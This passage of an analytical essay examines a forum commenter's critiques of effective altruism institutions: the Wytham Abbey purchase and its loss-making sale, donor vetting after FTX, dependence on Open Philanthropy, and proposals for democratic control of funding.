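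Koehler answered that 80,000 Hours had no formal approach, that whom to ask for advice was a hard problem, and that an adviser would ideally have both expertise and shared values. Koehler said the usual obstacle to consulting more experts was that the organisation knew too few people who had the expertise, whom it believed to be highly credible, and who would give it their time. Experts' values were not usually the obstacle, though people who shared the organisation's values tended to be more excited to work with it.

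That is candid and concedes part of Raveh's point. If like-minded experts are easier to find and keener to help, most advisers will be like-minded even if nobody selects for it. Their like-mindedness does little harm when the question is which careers do the most good by the organisation's own values, since an outsider might answer a different question. It matters more for factual questions, such as when AGI will arrive. Longtermists have often come to that subject through the same few arguments, and 80,000 Hours has since built its strategy around the answer.

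Raveh's exchange about MIRI's preference for LessWrong raises a similar problem. The user who defended MIRI on grounds of speed also thought press coverage could complement writing directly for readers. Speed is a good reason to answer this month's news on a blog, but a poor reason to keep a decades-old position out of journals. Peer review would have put the argument before referees MIRI hadn't chosen, though it couldn't have settled whether advanced AI will kill everyone.

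### The price of Wytham Abbey

Raveh's most concrete criticism of an EA institution is about Wytham Abbey, a fifteenth-century manor near Oxford that the charity Effective Ventures bought in April 2022 as a venue for conferences and workshops. Effective Ventures included several central EA organisations, among them the Centre for Effective Altruism and, at that time, 80,000 Hours. The money came from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the largest funder in effective altruism. According to Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation*, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling £17,324,697 to buy, renovate and run the Abbey.

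In 2026 Raveh wrote on their quick-takes page that Effective Ventures had sold the Abbey in February for £5.95 million, after paying just under £15 million. Some people had defended the purchase as an investment, saying the £15 million wasn't really gone. Raveh thought the sale showed that this defence was wrong, since "the whole thing cost about £9 million".

Raveh's figures are right, but his date is wrong. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025) records a sale for £6 million, completed in November 2025, and an £8,593,798 write-down of the Abbey's value. Including about £450,000 of depreciation since the purchase, the Abbey's value fell £9 million from its cost of about £15 million. Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) gives the price as £5.95 million, so the £6 million is presumably rounded.

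The sale was completed on 11 November 2025, a date the charity's chief executive had announced on the forum. Raveh mistakenly dated it to February, probably because the press reported the accounts then. Protos' *FTX-linked Effective Ventures sells UK manor at $14.5M loss* puts the loss at £10.7 million, but it treats £17 million as the value of the house. That was roughly the total of the grants, which also covered renovation and running costs.

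£9 million is therefore the better figure for the building alone, but it is too low for the whole project. If Effective Ventures spent both grants in full, the project cost about £11.4 million, net of the sale, for two years of events.

Raveh added in the same thread, "to be entirely fair", that an outside donor had given the money specifically for this purchase, so Effective Ventures still came out ahead. Raveh thought the donor was Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, but hadn't found a source. Open Philanthropy directs the couple's giving, so this was at least close. But the correction is too generous, because Open Philanthropy had planned for the proceeds of any sale to replace some of its own and other funders' future grants to Effective Ventures. Regardless of who had owned the house, a lower price left less money for other projects.

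Among other users who tried to explain the loss, one thought that Effective Ventures had sold in a hurry to escape bad publicity and could have saved a great deal by waiting, but then qualified the claim. The house had been on the market for 18 months. Protos reports that the asking price started at £15 million, fell to £12 million a year later, and then fell to just under £6 million. The charity's advisers blamed weak demand for country estates, and the charity decided that keeping the house would mean speculating on property prices.

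Another user thought it had probably overpaid for a building with high upkeep and very few possible buyers. That probably explains at least part of the 60 per cent fall in under four years, which is hard to attribute to the market alone.

### Whether buying it made sense

Forum users had argued about the purchase three years earlier. In *Reflections on Wytham Abbey*, nikos (2023) complained more about Effective Ventures' silence than about the house. Effective Ventures had made no formal announcement, and nine months after the purchase it still hadn't explained its reasoning in detail.

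Jan Kulveit, who led an organisation sponsoring a similar venue near Prague, replied that the discussion was a sign of the forum's decline. He compared it to a committee that quickly approves a nuclear reactor and then argues for hours about a bicycle shed, because everybody understands bicycle sheds. He thought the purchase was sensible because, by late 2021, existential risk work had billions of dollars committed to it but fewer than a thousand people doing it. Organising events took up those people's time, so it was worth spending money to save some of it. He put the effective cost of the purchase in the low millions of pounds and thought a quick calculation was enough to justify it.

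nikos answered that the way someone builds a bicycle shed tells you whether to trust them with a reactor. Users were arguing about process partly because Effective Ventures hadn't published the numbers they would need to argue about anything else. Jeroen Willems, who had no strong opinion on the purchase itself, asked what an awful purchase would imply about the same people's other spending, including on AI. Kulveit accepted that this was a fair form of argument. He just thought the purchase said little about the people involved, and that what it did say was mostly to their credit.

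A user called moonjurassic suspected self-serving bias, because people can easily think of reasons why their organisation needs a beautiful house. They would have preferred any property of the same size within 30 kilometres of Oxford that was half as expensive and half as luxurious. They also warned that a luxurious property was less likely to find a buyer at its original price.

Moonjurassic was right about the resale, and Kulveit's estimate of the cost was several times too low. This weakens Kulveit's claim that a quick calculation was enough, because the calculation depended on the resale value, which was the part most likely to be wrong. It doesn't prove the purchase was unreasonable in 2022, when nobody knew what the house would sell for.

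The events would have had to be very valuable to make up for the £9 million lost on the building. One forum user had estimated that putting up 100 people elsewhere for three nights would cost about £60,000. At that rate, the loss would have paid for 150 such events, or about three a fortnight for the two years the Abbey operated. This leaves out events that happened only because the Abbey existed, which may have been its main benefit.

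Open Philanthropy was not convinced that the benefits were large enough. Max Daniel, who did most of the work on its evaluation, recommended that it stop funding the project and that Effective Ventures sell the house. Open Philanthropy said it had approved the grant when Bankman-Fried's FTX was promising enormous sums, which made money look plentiful and lowered its bar for funding. The same grant would not have qualified after FTX collapsed.

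One of the Abbey's original backers admitted underestimating the cost of staff and maintenance, and had hoped for more really excellent events. The backer also thought keeping the house might have looked wise by the early 2030s.

### The scandal joke and the vetting of donors

Raveh had already joked about the decision to sell in *EA is now scandal-constrained*, the 2024 April Fools' post. Effective altruists have long argued about whether their movement is short of money or talented people. Raveh announced that it was now short of scandals, because several had ended. Bankman-Fried had received a 25-year prison sentence, an investigation concerning a senior figure in the movement had presented its findings, and Wytham Abbey was for sale. Raveh cited Open Philanthropy's part in that sale as evidence that it was less willing to fund new scandals.

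Raveh's remedies follow the movement's usual ways of solving problems. Raveh suggests that EA Funds, which makes grants to small projects, open a Scandal Fund to guarantee a continuous supply of scandals. The Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team, which deals with misconduct and conflicts, would hire someone to look for hidden scandals, and Bostrom would publish a book. One commenter joined in with data, in the style of an EA charity comparison, on how much more impact the best scandals have than the rest.

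The joke is that the movement's own funders and leaders produce scandals the way they produce any other programme. This is unfair as an account of how the scandals came about, since they had little in common. But very few people made the financial decisions to buy a manor and to have the movement rely on Bankman-Fried, and many more had to answer for them.

The Charity Commission's finding on Effective Ventures is milder than the satire. The commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened an inquiry after FTX went bankrupt. Civil Society reports that the inquiry, which ended in May 2024, found weaknesses in the charity's governance but concluded that the trustees had tried to fix them at the earliest opportunity.

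FTX had given Effective Ventures over $26 million, which the charity later paid back. Many effective altruists concluded that their organisations should look harder at their donors. Raveh doubted this, arguing that checking whether businesses are run responsibly was out of scope for EA in general. Another user replied that any charity has to judge whether its leaders and major donors are suitable. Raveh agreed that somebody should check, but didn't want EA organisations to employ people to do it. Raveh asked whether most charities have such staff, and thought organisations could instead hire "auditors or whomever".

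An outsider has a clear advantage because the donor under investigation doesn't help pay their salary year after year. But an ordinary audit wouldn't be enough, because it covers the charity's accounts and not the donor's business. The auditor's report in Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) warns that an audit is less likely to detect a breach of the law the further the breach is from the transactions in the accounts. Wrongdoing inside a donor's company is far removed from those transactions.

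Raveh's "or whomever" could include specialist investigators, who would be more useful. A charity would still need a staff member to decide when to call them in and how to respond to unwelcome findings, so the disagreement is smaller than it first looks.

### Dependence on one funder

Before buying the Abbey, Effective Ventures had agreed to sell it if Open Philanthropy judged it not cost-effective enough and asked for a sale. Some users thought the real reason for selling was public relations, which they considered a bad basis for effective altruists' decisions. The trustees formally made the decision, but another user replied that they could have refused only by damaging the charity's relationship with the funder that supplied most of its budget.

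In *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA* (2023), MacAskill estimated that Open Philanthropy supplied around 70 per cent of the money for building the EA movement, not counting money for causes such as malaria. A movement-building project with a budget of $1 million a year or more probably needed its support. Effective Ventures housed most movement-building work. MacAskill also named 17 people, including himself, as senior figures in the movement, and all of them had worked at Open Philanthropy or held a senior position at Effective Ventures.

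He nevertheless thought that nobody was in charge. No one owns the name "effective altruism", and anyone can start a project under it. He judged the movement to be fairly decentralised, to about the same degree as Protestantism or Buddhism. In his view it had the worst of both worlds, because outsiders treated it as a single body but it lacked the coordination of one. On balance he favoured less centralisation, including more large donors.

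One critic answered that MacAskill had described who legally controls the movement, but that a very small group had the real power. If those people hold an invitation-only "leaders' forum", as they then did in most years, others will reasonably conclude that they are in charge. That seems right, and one of MacAskill's own examples supports it. He pointed out that Open Philanthropy had funded Probably Good, a careers organisation whose founders thought 80,000 Hours was lacking in important ways. This shows that Open Philanthropy tolerates competition, but Probably Good still had to ask the same funder for money.

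The 70 per cent figure is more than three years old. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) reports that it still depended on Open Philanthropy for most of its funding in the year to June 2025. This report covers only one charity, so it can't replace an estimate for the whole movement.

The legal structure has changed more. In November 2023 the trustees decided to turn the charity's projects into independent organisations and eventually close it. The Centre for the Governance of AI left in November 2024. Over the next five months Forethought, which studies the transition to superintelligent AI, also left, followed by 80,000 Hours and Non-Trivial, which runs a fellowship for teenagers. Raveh once jokingly suggested setting up an umbrella organisation called Control, so that all the others could spin out of it. Two other organisations, the Centre for Effective Altruism and EA Funds, began to merge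 in July 2025.

Separate boards help because a crisis at one organisation no longer puts the others at legal risk. They do much less to reduce the concentration of influence if they all apply to the same funder.

### Who should decide how the money is spent

Some critics wanted more radical change. Carla Zoe Cremer proposed that within five years EA should make its funding decisions collectively, starting with experiments on small pots of money. The essay *The EA community does not own its donors' money* (2023) is a reply to her and to *Doing EA Better*, a later set of proposals.

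The essay mainly argues that a foundation doesn't owe a group its money just because it listens to the group's advice. Critics also have no good way to force a change. EA organisations could jointly refuse Open Philanthropy's grants, but that would put their staff's livelihoods at risk and frighten off new donors. The essay also argues that Open Philanthropy's leaders are much better at choosing grants than members picked by lottery would be. It accepts more community input into EA Funds, since that programme belonged to the movement in a way that a private foundation doesn't.

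Moskovitz wrote in the comments that he had seriously considered Cremer's proposal and would have liked to share the decisions, because he doesn't enjoy the responsibility. He gave up on it because he couldn't see how to define the electorate. Anyone can call themselves an effective altruist, and with large sums at stake, people would join to vote. He also worried that voters would favour popular causes over neglected ones, and noted that one of the top-rated funds on Giving What We Can's site was for climate change.

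The problem of the electorate is serious, but it is a stronger argument against handing over a foundation's whole budget than against small experiments. One commenter suggested that an organisation could be mostly democratic while its board kept a veto, perhaps only over large sums. Another expected democratic institutions to be worse than the existing ones but still wanted to try them in parallel, because two flawed systems might fund different things.

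A separate objection is that the usual arguments for democracy also apply to people outside effective altruism. If people should have a say in decisions that affect them, then Kenyans should decide about bed nets in Kenya, and members of a mostly Western movement have no special claim to decide. Raveh's view that AI researchers need to hear from people affected by AI has the same implication, since most of those people are not effective altruists.

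One user argued that the many people who gave up well-paid careers to work on the movement's priorities own part of what the donors hold, because they did so on the understanding that others would earn the money and both groups would have some say over it. But the same user wanted people's influence to depend on how much good they had already done, which would be very different from one person, one vote.

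A funder can have too much influence even if, as the essay rightly says, the money is its own, because people who hope for its grants may keep their criticism to themselves. More large donors would help with this without anyone having to define the electorate, but they are hard to find.

In comments on EA institutions, Raveh mostly asks for better judgement and more attention to people outside the movement. They do not propose democratic control of EA money in any comment known to be theirs. Their requests are closer to another of Cremer's proposals, that every EA institution halve its reliance on EA funding within five years, so that it has to convince non-members that its work is good. A policy research group like the Centre for the Governance of AI could plausibly do this. The Centre for Effective Altruism would find it much harder, since few people outside effective altruism want to pay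 to expand the movement.
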